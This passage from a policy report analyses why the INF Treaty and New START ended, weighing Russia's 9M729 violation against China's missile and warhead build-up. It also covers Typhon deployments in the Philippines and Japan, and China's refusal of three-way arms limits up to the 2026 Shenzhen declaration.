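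The two powers also had little to offer in exchange. Moscow had returned to the talks in 1985 after American missiles arrived in Europe, but by 2007 the United States had no such missiles to withdraw. Jim Thomas, a defence analyst who testified with Pifer and Rademaker in 2014, thought China could be persuaded the same way. He argued that experts had also doubted the Soviets would ever give up their missiles, and that China might join if it expected its neighbours or the United States to deploy similar ones. But the treaty barred the United States from producing or flight-testing such missiles, so while it stayed in the treaty, it had to make that prospect believable without doing either.

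### The American argument for leaving

The case against the treaty became prominent in the United States in 2011. John Bolton, a former ambassador to the UN and later President Trump's national security adviser, co-wrote a newspaper article that urged Washington to bring other countries into the treaty or leave it. Over the next few years, others developed the argument more fully and put more emphasis on China.

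The argument's first premise is that states outside the treaty have large numbers of the missiles it bans, which nobody disputed. The second is that those missiles threaten the United States even though they cannot reach it. Thomas told Congress that China's missiles were a pillar of its strategy for keeping American forces out of the western Pacific. Testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2015 identified them as a major reason America's conventional military advantage in the region was eroding. In March 2018 Harris told senators that they endangered American ships and bases.

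The argument then holds only if the treaty is what prevents an effective reply. When Senator Tom Cotton asked Harris in 2017 how many such missiles he had, the admiral answered, "I have none, sir." But the United States had plenty of missiles on ships and aircraft, so supporters of leaving also had to show that ground-launched ones would add something. Thomas argued that launchers on land are cheaper, so the same money buys more of them, and that they are hard to destroy because they can move around or sit in hardened shelters.

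Pifer doubted this part of the argument. He said that the Pentagon had no plans for such missiles and that NATO members, Japan and South Korea were unlikely to accept them. If based in the continental United States, he added, the missiles could reach targets only in the Western Hemisphere. RAND's *Facing the Missile Challenge* found that only China's missile forces might justify an American response with similar missiles, but that other weapons might be cheaper and more flexible.

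The last premise is that nobody can repair the treaty. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* (2015), the record of the 2014 hearing, Thomas wanted Washington to try to repair it first. He proposed inviting other countries to join and, if they refused, asking Russia to amend the treaty to allow conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges up to 2,000 km outside Europe. If both failed, he thought the United States might have to leave. He wanted the government to keep checking for a "tipping point when the costs of arms control overtake its benefits" and thought it might be close. The inequality in the previous section is the same comparison of costs and benefits.

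Russia's cheating strengthened the argument. Harris told senators that only two countries had signed the treaty and one of them did not follow it, so it was "a unilateral limitation on us". But he did not ask to leave the treaty. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said the United States followed it "religiously, as we should", and wanted to look at renegotiating it.

Rademaker agreed with much of this, but in 2014 he still advised against withdrawing. He thought it increasingly hard to explain why the ban should apply only to the United States and four Soviet successor states, and he expected the treaty to fail in time. He argued that Russia wanted to be rid of the treaty, so Washington should make Moscow bear the political consequences of ending it.

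### From the 2014 finding to the end of the treaty

According to the Congressional Research Service, as early as 2008 the United States spotted activity that raised doubts about Russia's compliance with the INF Treaty. The Obama administration began telling members of Congress in late 2011 and raised the matter with Moscow in 2013. In July 2014 the State Department formally found Russia in violation, without naming the missile or publishing its evidence.

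Four years later, Coats explained how Russia had allegedly done it. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to a range of less than 500 km, which was also legal for a short-range missile. Each test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range. Coats said Russia had finished the test programme by 2015. It apparently began deploying the missile in December 2016.

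Russia denied all of this. After the United States published the missile's name in late 2017, Russia acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but described it as an upgraded short-range missile that had flown less than 480 km at its maximum range. Russia also made accusations of its own, including that US missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The treaty's joint commission met in November 2016, for the first time in at least nine years, and again in December 2017, but settled nothing.

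In December 2017, on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, the Trump administration announced that it would combine further diplomacy with economic penalties for companies involved in the 9M729. It would also study conventional ground-launched missiles, as the treaty allowed. It promised to drop the penalties and the study if Russia complied. Congress went further in the defence act for 2018, directing the Pentagon to begin a programme to develop a new ground-launched cruise missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*.

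On 20 October 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russia's non-compliance as a key reason. The two sides met in Geneva on 15 January 2019 in a last attempt to save it. Russia offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not fly beyond the treaty's limit, if the Americans would show that their launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. The United States rejected the offer and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment. Eight days later Russia exhibited the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and the press. American and NATO officials stayed away, and the Americans argued that no one could tell the missile's range from a canister on display.

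The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019. In June, NATO defence ministers were still calling on Russia to return to compliance and said they had no intention of deploying new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. Russia kept the 9M729 missile, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August.

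## How far China's missiles explain the end of the INF Treaty

When the United States gave notice in February 2019 that it was leaving the INF Treaty, it blamed only Russia. In the months before, President Trump and his senior officials had also complained about China, and since 2024 the US Army has kept a new ground-launched missile system in the Philippines, within range of the Chinese mainland. This leaves two explanations. Russia may have ended the treaty by breaking it with the 9M729 missile, or China's build-up may have made the ban such a military disadvantage that Washington wanted to leave anyway, and the Russian breach gave it a respectable reason.

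### The reasons Washington gave

Trump announced the decision to leave the treaty on 20 October 2018, while talking to reporters in Elko, Nevada. At first he spoke only about Russia, which he said had violated the agreement for many years. He mentioned China a few minutes later, when a reporter asked whether he planned to build the banned weapons. According to the White House transcript, he said that the United States would have to, unless Russia and China both came to him and everyone agreed not to. If they were building such missiles while the United States kept to the agreement, he said, "that's unacceptable". He then went back to talking about violations, although China had never signed the treaty and so could not violate it.

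In Moscow three days later, John Bolton, his national security adviser, made the point about China more carefully. He raised Russia's violations and then, The Washington Times (2018) reported, described the treaty as a Cold War agreement between two countries "in a multipolar ballistic missile world". On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. According to the Arms Control Association, he also said there was no reason to "cede this crucial military advantage to revisionist powers like China". In a fact sheet of 1 February 2019, the White House again blamed Russia but added that China and Iran each had more than 1,000 INF-range missiles.

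The formal notice, a day later, left China out. *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019), a note published by the American Society of International Law, quotes the State Department's announcement that the extraordinary events jeopardising America's supreme interests arose "from Russia's continued noncompliance". The treaty would survive if Russia destroyed every 9M729, with its launchers and equipment, within six months. An op-ed in The Moscow Times (2019) that set out the American case said Washington was prepared to consider revoking the notice if Russia did so. If China's missiles were the real reason for leaving, the offer risked keeping the United States in the treaty should Russia accept, though that risk was small after more than five years of Russian denials.

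Washington had good reasons to name only Russia even if it was also thinking about China. It wanted to suspend its obligations at once, and it justified this by citing Russia's material breach. China had breached nothing, so a complaint about China alone would have left the United States bound for another six months. Naming Russia also kept the allies' support. Trump's announcement in October had reportedly dismayed European governments, but NATO's *Statement on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), issued by the alliance's foreign ministers on the day of Pompeo's ultimatum, strongly supported the finding against Russia. The ministers would have found it much harder to endorse leaving for the sake of the military balance in the Pacific, because the treaty protected Europe. Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, accepted that Russia's violations had made the end "unavoidable",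 but she complained that Washington and Moscow had cancelled a treaty "essentially designed for Europe" and left the Europeans "sitting there".

The notice is therefore weak evidence that China did not matter. The speeches are only slightly better evidence that it did, because an administration that disliked the treaty for other reasons could have added China to strengthen its case. The Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS) in Washington argued in a 2018 commentary that this is what happened. It thought the decision made sense only as part of Trump's general hostility to agreements that restrict the United States, and that he should have said so. Zhao (2018), in *Why China Is Worried About the End of the INF Treaty*, also saw Trump's impulsiveness and Bolton's influence in the decision, but thought a widespread, long-standing worry in Washington about China's missiles mattered more.

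The order of events suggests that Bolton's influence explains at least the timing of the withdrawal. Russia apparently began deploying the 9M729 in December 2016. In December 2017, the Trump administration, which knew about the deployment, announced a plan to bring Russia back into compliance. Bolton, who had called for leaving or widening the treaty since 2011, became national security adviser in April 2018, and Trump announced the withdrawal that October. The Congressional Research Service says the withdrawal announcement surprised many observers because of the earlier plan. The Arms Control Association's *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty* says the decision seems to have been made quickly and with strong influence from Bolton. Neither Russia's missiles nor China's had changed enough in the ten months between the two announcements to explain the reversal.

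Russia's breach also involved far fewer missiles than China had. Brookes (2019), an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, told NATO parliamentarians in a speech published as *The INF Treaty* that by 2017 Russia had reportedly deployed at least one battalion of 9M729s, with four launchers of six missiles each, or 24 missiles in all. He had also seen reports of more units. China had more than a thousand missiles of the types the treaty banned. Brookes called the Russian violation "only half of the story" and thought the Chinese build-up also justified leaving the treaty.

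### Whether the United States needed missiles on land

Critics of the China argument mostly replied that the United States already had substitutes. ICAS quotes General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who told Congress in 2017 that the treaty left "no military requirements we cannot currently satisfy." He said the United States needed to strike targets at the banned ranges but did not need ground-based weapons to do it. But in the same year Admiral Harris told senators that restrictions on land-based weapons were hindering the effort to keep up with China.

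Both officers could be right, because Selva was talking about whether the United States could hit the targets and Harris about how it was doing against a rival that was building quickly. Selva also said "currently", which left open what would happen if China got better at keeping American ships and aircraft at a distance.

*Leaving the INF Treaty Won't Help Trump Counter China* (Vaddi 2019), written at the Carnegie Endowment two days before the notice, makes the most detailed case for substitutes. Vaddi accepts that China's missiles could endanger American forces thousands of kilometres from its coast, but disputes that leaving the treaty is the remedy. The Navy had four submarines that could each carry 154 Tomahawk cruise missiles, 616 in all, and it was adding room for up to 28 more Tomahawks to each new attack submarine. Submarines are hard to find, and Vaddi considers them a significant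 American advantage over China.

Supporters of leaving the treaty replied that land-based missiles would be cheaper, because a truck costs far less than a ship or a bomber. Vaddi answers with the prices below, in 2016 dollars. The last column divides the cost of each fully loaded platform by the number of missiles it carries.

| Weapon | Cost of platform | Missiles carried | Cost of each missile | Total per missile carried |
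|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pershing II on its launcher | About $14 million | 1 | $10.7 million | About $25 million |
| B-1B bomber with air-launched cruise missiles | $400 million | 24 | About $1.2 million | About $18 million |
| Destroyer with Tomahawks | Up to $1.8 billion | 90 | $1–3 million | Up to $21–23 million |

On these figures the land-based missile is the most expensive of the three, and the ship and the bomber can also do other jobs. But the land-based missile in this comparison is the Pershing II, a ballistic missile from the 1980s that cost about nine times as much as a Tomahawk. If the same $14 million launcher carried four Tomahawks, the total would be less than $5 million a missile. Vaddi's figures therefore count against new ballistic missiles but not against putting an existing cruise missile on a truck, which the Army later did. His comparison also leaves out that the Navy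 had already paid for its ships, so adding a Tomahawk to an empty launch tube cost only the price of the missile.

But a destroyer has a limited number of those tubes, needs some of them for the missiles that defend it, and usually has to return to port to reload. This is part of the debate over "magazine depth", meaning how many missiles a force can keep firing before it runs out. Launchers on land give a force more places to fire from, but if they use the same missiles as the Navy, the total stock grows only if factories also produce more. Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin Typhon Passes Two and a Half Years in Philippine Inventory*, from October 2026, reports that the services still say they want bigger stocks.

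The two sides also disagreed about which weapons would survive a Chinese attack. ICAS argued that ships and aircraft can move, while land-based missiles cannot without mobile launchers, which the United States did not have in 2018. This objection was weak because the Army could build mobile launchers, and soon did. Vaddi argued more convincingly that mobile launchers are hard to find only if they have room to move. Guam, the obvious American base, is about 30 miles long and 10 miles wide. Chinese experts make the same point about the small islands near Taiwan, where the terrain makes it hard to move or hide launchers and easy to spot supply ships. According to Military Times' *US Army long-range fires make a splash on the frontline with China* (2026), American war games also show that resupplying these islands would be difficult.

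Another objection is that leaving the treaty would not have reduced the damage China's missiles could do. They threatened mainly Taiwan and American bases in the region, mostly with conventional warheads, and American land-based missiles could not stop any of them from wrecking a runway. Under the inequality set out earlier in this report, damage that the United States would suffer with or without the treaty is no reason to leave. The reply is that the Army's missiles would have other targets, such as the ships and ports China would need for an invasion. *US Typhon turns Okinawa into missile outpost*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, warns that launchers in Okinawa and the Philippines could hit vessels around Taiwan from north and south.

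But the Army could do much of the work of attacking ships without breaking the treaty. *MRC Typhon*, from the Czech news site Volný, puts the range of the new system's anti-ship missile, the SM-6, at about 320 km, well under the treaty's threshold. The treaty did stop the Army from firing Tomahawks at targets deep inland, but ships and submarines could already do that.

New land-based missiles could also make a crisis more dangerous. Vaddi thought they would increase China's fear of a first strike on its nuclear-armed mobile missiles. China might then fit warheads to its missiles earlier in a crisis, or mistake an incoming conventional missile for a nuclear one and launch its own. Zhao reported the same fear among Chinese strategists, who believed it would compel Beijing to build up its nuclear forces.

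On the evidence of 2018 and 2019, Selva was right that the treaty did not stop the United States from hitting the targets it needed to. Supporters of withdrawal had a good argument that truck-mounted cruise missiles would hit some of those targets for less money. Saving money can be worthwhile, but it is far from the emergency the withdrawal clause describes.

### Whether any ally would host them

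Land-based Tomahawks are of little use against China unless a country close enough to it will host them. Guam was politically the easiest place to put them because it is American territory, but Vaddi puts it nearly 3,000 km from China and ICAS 4,000 km, both beyond the range of any US cruise missile at the time. Australia is further away, more than 4,000 km from the headquarters of China's South Sea Fleet. Much of China is over 5,500 km from Australia, so reaching it would take intercontinental missiles, which New START did not let the United States base abroad.

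That left the countries nearer China, and the critics, like Pifer before them, expected all of them to refuse. Vaddi went through the candidates one by one:

- Japan's prime minister had called the American withdrawal "undesirable", and by custom the governor of the prefecture would have to agree to a base.
- South Korea had accepted an American missile-defence battery in 2016, and China's informal sanctions had then cost its economy more than $7 billion.
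- In the Philippines, President Rodrigo Duterte was seeking Chinese investment and had said that China already possessed the South China Sea.
- Missiles on Taiwan would increase the risk of war.

Vaddi also warned that even an ally willing to host the missiles might demand a say in firing them and then, under Chinese pressure, refuse to let the Americans use them in a war that did not directly threaten it.

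Two of these forecasts turned out to be wrong. Typhon, the Army's first ground-launched missile system since the treaty, fires both Tomahawks and SM-6s. According to Volný, the Army received the first battery in late 2022. Vaddi had expected new missiles to take many years, but Typhon was quicker because the Army adapted weapons the Navy already had. It arrived in the Philippines in 2024, after Duterte had left office. Its commander said in a conference talk reported by Military Times that Manila had requested the deployment. The table lists its longer deployments in the Philippines and Japan.

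| Location | Dates | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 2024 to the present, more than 30 months by October 2026 | Training; first fired there in May 2026, at a target nearly 400 miles (about 640 km) away |
| Iwakuni, Japan | August to November 2025 | An exercise in September |
| Kanoya, Japan | June to October 2026 | Exercises in June and September |
| Kadena, on Okinawa, Japan | From October 2026 | Storage, with no end date |

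Neither country has formally accepted a permanent base. The Japanese defence minister said the move to Kadena would not be permanent (Japan Today's *U.S. Typhon missile system to be stored at Okinawa air base*), and American officials told Tokyo the same. The mayor of Kadena does not believe this. In a protest reported by Xinhua's *Town in Japan's Okinawa protests planned storage of U.S. Typhon missile system* (2026), he pointed out that nobody had set an end date and feared the arrangement would become permanent. Global Times is a propaganda outlet, but the dates in the table fit the repeated tactic it describes, of bringing launchers in for an exercise and then keeping them.

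The critics were right that an open request for a base would be hard to grant, but they did not foresee that a series of exercises could achieve much the same thing. Either host could still ask the Americans to remove the launchers, which is the weakness Vaddi described. A launcher stored at a large, well-known air base also loses the main advantage of being mobile.

### What followed the treaty

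Thomas, Bolton and others had argued that leaving would let the United States put affordable missiles on land in Asia. That has happened, but on a small scale. A Typhon battery has four launchers, and a Russian military analyst, Yuri Knutov, told the newspaper Vzglyad that each can hold four Tomahawks, so a battery can fire 16 before reloading. If the Army has a full battery in each country, the two batteries can fire 32, about a third of what one destroyer can carry. The Army plans five batteries in all, which could fire 80.

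China's force has grown much faster than that. The Pentagon's 2024 report on China's military estimated that China had about 1,300 medium-range ballistic missiles, 500 intermediate-range ones and 400 ground-launched cruise missiles. Those 2,200 missiles can all fly more than 1,000 km, and the Pentagon's estimate for the same group in 2019 was 500 to 1,150. With some 900 short-range missiles, China had about 3,100 below intercontinental range, and Typhon has not yet come close to closing the gap. Vaddi had warned that China was better placed than the United States to win a race in such missiles because it had the factories, the trained crews and the territory. Zhao had expected China to respond to the American withdrawal by investing more. But China was already building quickly before 2019, so the figures do not show that the withdrawal sped it up.

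American commanders now make a different case for land-based missiles, which supporters originally argued would be the cheap option. General Ronald Clark, who commands the Army in the Pacific, told a conference in October 2026 that moving launchers around the region gives adversaries "pause". Typhon's commander, Major General Bernard Harrington, wants to use cheap long-range drones and unmanned boats alongside it, partly to save the expensive missiles for targets that need them.

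Withdrawing from the treaty also failed to bring China into negotiations. Trump had said in Elko that he would be "extremely happy" if everyone agreed to give up such missiles, but China responded to the American notice by opposing any attempt to extend the treaty to more countries. Thomas had hoped that the prospect of American missiles in Asia would change China's position, as Pershing IIs had changed Moscow's. The few launchers in the Philippines and Japan are a poor test of his idea, because NATO had planned a much larger deployment of 572 missiles in Europe.

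The United States did less in Europe. It planned to station a Typhon unit in Germany but cancelled the deployment, and Volný reports that Germany decided in summer 2026 to buy Typhon and Tomahawks itself. If the United States had left the treaty mainly to answer the 9M729, Europe would have been the obvious place for its new missiles, so the deployments fit the China explanation better. They are only indirect evidence of US motives in 2018, because a government can use a freedom for purposes it did not have in mind when it gained it, and Germany's decision came eight years later.

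When the treaty was ending, President Putin promised that Russia would not deploy ground-launched missiles of the range the treaty banned in any region until American ones arrived there, according to a statement published by the Russian Embassy in Sri Lanka. The promise did not restrict the 9M729, which Russia insisted had a shorter range. On 4 August 2025 Russia's foreign ministry announced that the country no longer considered itself bound by the promise, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia, including Typhon in the Philippines.

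Russia also sent Japan a protest note on 3 September 2026. Knutov called Typhon's arrival in Japan a direct result of the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty and said its Tomahawks could reach the most developed parts of the Russian Far East. Russia, the other former party to the treaty, thus objected to missiles that the United States had justified mainly by China's build-up.

### If Russia had complied, or China had not built up

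Without the 9M729, the United States could still have left by naming China's build-up as its extraordinary event, since the build-up was plainly related to the treaty's subject. Washington had already left the ABM Treaty without accusing Russia of breaking it. In Interfax's *U.S. National Security Advisor John Bolton* (2018), the record of his Moscow press conference, Bolton recalls coming to the city in 2001 to deliver the news of that withdrawal.

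Leaving would have been much harder, though. The United States could not have suspended the treaty straight away, and NATO would have been unlikely to give its full support. In Congress, Senator Tom Cotton backed the withdrawal because Russia was cheating and China was stockpiling missiles, but Senator Rand Paul called it a "big, big mistake" despite the Russian breach. Supporters would also have had to explain why Selva saw no unmet military need and why Harris had asked only to look at renegotiating. Under most presidents the treaty would probably have outlasted 2019, perhaps with an attempt to amend it as Thomas had suggested, but it is hard to be confident of that with Trump and Bolton in office.

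The comparison also assumes that Russia could have kept complying with the treaty while its neighbours armed, but Russia may not have wanted to. According to the op-ed in The Moscow Times, senior Russian officials were asking as early as 2004 whether Washington would like both countries to leave together. If Russia built the 9M729 because it worried about its neighbours' missiles, the growing strength of states outside the treaty helped cause both the breach and the American response. But China was only one of those states. Russia also complained about American missile defences, and the 9M729 could reach most of Europe. Pifer noted that after Russia proposed widening the treaty, it did almost nothing to make that happen, which suggests that its neighbours' missiles were partly an excuse.

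If Russia had violated the INF Treaty but China had not built up its missiles, the United States would probably have stayed in the treaty longer. It had kept to the ABM Treaty despite a Soviet violation. In 1983 American intelligence found the Soviet Union building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 800 km from the nearest border. The ABM Treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outwards, and this one faced east across Russia. The Reagan administration called it a violation and later considered declaring a material breach, but it kept observing the treaty while it negotiated new ones, including the INF Treaty. In 1990 the Soviets agreed to dismantle the radar.

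The 9M729 was harder to tolerate than a radar because it could hit European cities. Yet the Obama administration also tolerated the missile after formally finding Russia in violation in 2014. Pifer's doubts that year about building and basing American missiles applied to Europe as much as to Asia, and he added that withdrawal would free Russia to deploy openly. Vaddi and Perkovich (2019), in *Statement on the INF Treaty and Recommendations for Managing the Fallout*, still advised against matching Russia missile for missile. Without China, these objections would have remained a strong argument for staying in the treaty and pressing Russia to comply. Trump might have left anyway to punish Russia, since he objected to the United States being the only country bound, but he would have had little use for the freedom to deploy the banned missiles.

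James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist whom Vaddi and Perkovich quote, mostly blames Russia for the treaty's end, but also gives the United States a smaller share of the blame for "failing to explore creative options to save the treaty". China's missiles help to explain that failure because they made the treaty less worth saving for Washington, which in January 2019 turned down Russia's offer of a demonstration in exchange for a look at the American launchers in Romania. But by 2018 China had been adding missiles for more than twenty years, and the United States had stayed in the treaty. It left only after Russia deployed a banned missile and a president chose an adviser who wanted to leave.

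## The end of New START and China's refusal of three-way nuclear limits

In its formal notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty in 2019, the United States blamed Russia and did not mention China. It did cite China when New START ended. On 4 February 2026, the day before the treaty expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it was "impossible to do something that doesn't include China" because its stockpile was so large and growing so fast. In *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, Daryl Kimball (2026) took this as confirmation that President Trump would not keep the old limits with Russia alone. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for nuclear reductions, thought abandoning the limits was a mistake. China had refused three-way limits since 2020 and did so again that week.

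### What was left of the treaty by 2026

New START was the last in a series of American and Russian nuclear agreements that began in 1972. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, a warhead limit nearly 30 per cent below the one they agreed in 2002, according to Ahram Online's *China says it will not join nuclear talks 'at this stage'* (2026). Deployed warheads were those ready for use, so the limit excluded warheads in storage. It also excluded short-range "tactical" weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States. Each country could therefore meet the limit and still own about 5,000 warheads.

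The United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other's nuclear sites in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. When President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in 2023, he said Russia could not open its nuclear sites to Americans while Washington and its allies openly wanted Russia's defeat in Ukraine, but he promised to respect the treaty's caps (Isachenkov and Keaten, 2026, *Trump administration accuses China of secret nuclear tests*).

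The treaty allowed only one extension, which had already been used, so the two governments could keep its limits only through a new treaty or an informal promise. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides observe the limits for one more year. Trump at first called this a good idea but, according to Liang, never formally answered. On 5 February Trump wrote on social media that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead.

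American and Russian officials reportedly discussed a six-month informal arrangement in Abu Dhabi that week. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said on 17 February that he knew of no such agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said the United States could draw on its stored warheads if the president ordered it. Both countries appeared to be still observing the old limits that month, but either could abandon them without notice.

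### How far China caused the expiry

New START ended when it did because its negotiators had fixed its term in 2010. China's growth can help explain only why nothing replaced the treaty, and much of that explanation concerns Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Washington broke off its talks with Moscow on strategic stability, meaning a balance in which neither side could gain by striking first. Nobody then negotiated a successor, and the treaty had about a year left when the second Trump administration took office.

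The administration also had complaints about Russia that did not depend on China's growing arsenal. DiNanno called Russia's lead in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" and wanted any new treaty to cover Russia's new types of long-range weapon as well. Arab News' *US says new nuclear deal should include China* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that New START was "badly negotiated" and was being "grossly" violated.

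These complaints explain why Washington wanted a different treaty, but a one-year pause would have left all of them open for negotiation. Rubio cited China as the reason for refusing the pause. Trump had undercut that reason four weeks earlier, when he told The New York Times on 7 January that it would be "appropriate" for China to join a new treaty, "but I would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese". Kimball also saw no sign that the administration had proposed arms talks to Beijing since returning to office in 2025, which is odd if it regards China's participation as essential.

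Whether China had made the treaty's ceiling a real constraint on the United States depends on what American warheads are for. To be able to destroy all of China's roughly 550 launchers for long-range nuclear weapons, the United States would need at least one warhead for each. That is more than a third of the 1,550 warheads the treaty allowed, and the rest would have to cover Russia. It would need far fewer just to be sure of retaliating. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) bases its argument on retaliation and calls the American force more than sufficient to deter any adversary.

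Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, made a different objection at a Senate hearing two days before the treaty expired. Russia can quickly load stored warheads onto its missiles, and she did not want the United States to face that while also responding to China. On this view, China's growth made Russian restraint more valuable. The inequality set out earlier in this report does not account for this, because it treats the gain from the other party's restraint as fixed, when that gain may rise as the outsider grows stronger.

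Her argument seems right for a one-year pause. China had about 600 warheads in total, so it was not going to reach 1,550 within the year, and the United States could have added warheads from storage later if needed. Washington was acting on a forecast of China's future arsenal. China's growth probably did more to end New START than to end the INF Treaty, since Washington gave it as the reason for turning down Putin's offer. But the offer did not include inspections, and accepting it would have preserved for only one more year a treaty that the war in Ukraine had already badly weakened.

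### China's refusals from 2020 to early 2026

China's position on three-way limits has hardly changed since 2020, although its arsenal has more than doubled. In June of that year, American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna to discuss a successor to New START, which was due to expire in February 2021. The United States had invited China, which did not attend. In July Fu Cong, the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said that China would gladly join if the United States came down to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen. The United States would have had to cut its arsenal by more than 90 per cent. Kimball thinks Trump made no progress with Moscow that year partly because his advisers had persuaded him to insist on including China.

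China did hold talks with the United States alone. The two countries' officials met in Washington in November 2023 for what China called "consultations". *From declaration to feasibility*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the Americans pressed for more openness about China's arsenal and for steps to reduce the risk of war, and that the meeting achieved little. China suspended the talks in 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, according to the news site Lebanon24's summary of an American analysis. Beijing evidently cared more about punishing Washington over Taiwan than about continuing the talks.

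A 2025 Chinese white paper on arms control acknowledged an interest in reducing nuclear risks. ECFR reports that it proposed that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council adopt China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Critics called the proposal unenforceable and possibly counterproductive. A government can quickly drop such a pledge, and some US allies rely on the possibility that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them.

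When New START expired, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that his country's nuclear forces were on a "totally different scale" from those of the United States and Russia, and that China would not join disarmament talks "at this stage". The next day in Geneva, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, urged Washington to accept Putin's offer and resume talks with Moscow. So, like the outsiders in Barrett's model, China wanted the two larger powers to keep a limit that did not apply to it.

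### China's reasons

Beijing mainly argues that its arsenal is much smaller than those of Russia and the United States. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that in January 2026 Russia had about 5,420 warheads, the United States 5,042 and China 620. *Trump, Xi, Putin Hold First Nuclear Summit Amid Global Tensions*, an article from the American advocacy group AMAC, reports these figures and adds that the Russian and American totals include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

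China argues that this difference gives the states with the largest arsenals "special and primary responsibilities" for disarmament, so they should cut first and deeply, and others should join later. On 16 October 2026 China's new disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that the country with the largest arsenal should make "drastic and substantive reductions", according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). He evidently meant the United States, since he also quoted an American phrase about having the world's "most robust" deterrent, although Russia has more warheads by SIPRI's count. Li did not say how large the cuts should be, but Fu Cong had said in 2020 that the United States would have to come down to China's level.

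China also argues that its weapons are less dangerous because it plans only to retaliate, and that other countries therefore don't need to count its warheads to feel safe. In June 2026 a defence ministry spokesperson, Chen Xi, repeated that China would never use nuclear weapons first, kept its forces at the minimum its security required and never took part in arms races (Xinhua's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent, predictable* (2026)).

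Chinese strategists have long had another reason for refusing limits, though officials state it less often. A small force deters an attack only if some of it would survive, and an attacker who does not know how many missiles there are, or where they are, cannot be confident of destroying them all. Declarations and inspections would remove some of that uncertainty. This is the conflict between inspection and secrecy in Coe and Vaynman's model. The United States and Russia could accept inspectors more easily because each had far more weapons than the other could destroy.

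China's argument about the size of its arsenal is strong today, but it weakens each year the arsenal expands. Its argument for secrecy is weakening too, since a larger force is less vulnerable and satellites can photograph fixed missile silos. China may sincerely believe that it has kept to the minimum even though its arsenal has more than doubled, because the minimum force needed to retaliate after an attack grows if the attacker's missiles become more accurate or its defences improve. Kimball, who wants China to join talks, accepts that it is building because it fears an American first strike.

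### The American reply

American officials answer that the growth of China's arsenal matters more than its current size. Rubio wrote in February 2026 that the stockpile had grown from "the low 200s" in 2020 to more than 600 and would pass 1,000 by 2030. The Pentagon's latest annual report makes the same forecast but says the total stayed in the low 600s through 2024, according to WDBO's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (2026). SIPRI estimates that China has added about 100 warheads a year since 2023, faster than any other country.

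DiNanno also claimed in Geneva that China had taken advantage of American and Russian restraint to begin its expansion. The dates weaken this claim. Treaties had limited the two larger powers since the 1970s, but by Rubio's own figures China still had only 200 or so warheads in 2020, nearly fifty years later. China may have lacked the money or material to expand earlier, but it is at least as plausible that it was responding to what the United States could still do to it within the limits.

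The complaint about openness is harder to answer. DiNanno said that China's arsenal has "no limits, no transparency, no declarations, and no controls", which is true in the sense that no treaty requires China to report or limit its warheads. He also accused China of carrying out secret nuclear explosions, including one on 22 June 2020. Shen rejected the charge and said that Washington exaggerates China's expansion to escape its own duty to disarm.

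The organisation that monitors the global test ban detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but says it cannot tell from the data what caused them. Its network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and both events were far weaker. On-site inspections could help settle the matter, but the test-ban treaty allows them only after it takes effect, which it has not yet done. American and Chinese officials have discussed the accusation quietly this year. If the two countries had been exchanging data on their test sites, they might have settled the matter without inspectors.

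### The Shenzhen declaration

On 15 October 2026 Trump said that Washington was already talking to Moscow and Beijing about "denuclearisation", according to CNA's *Trump says he is talking to Russia and China about denuclearisation* (2026). Asked about this the next day, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that the United States should first meet its special responsibility to disarm, China Radio International reported. Five weeks later Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, the first formal meeting of the three countries' leaders.

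Only the last of the four points in their joint statement concerns nuclear weapons. In it, they reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and say they "will conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons (Xinhua's *Full text* (2026)). Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed the same sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and all five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT did so in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The promise of a dialogue among the three is new, but it comes with no date, agenda, limits or inspections.

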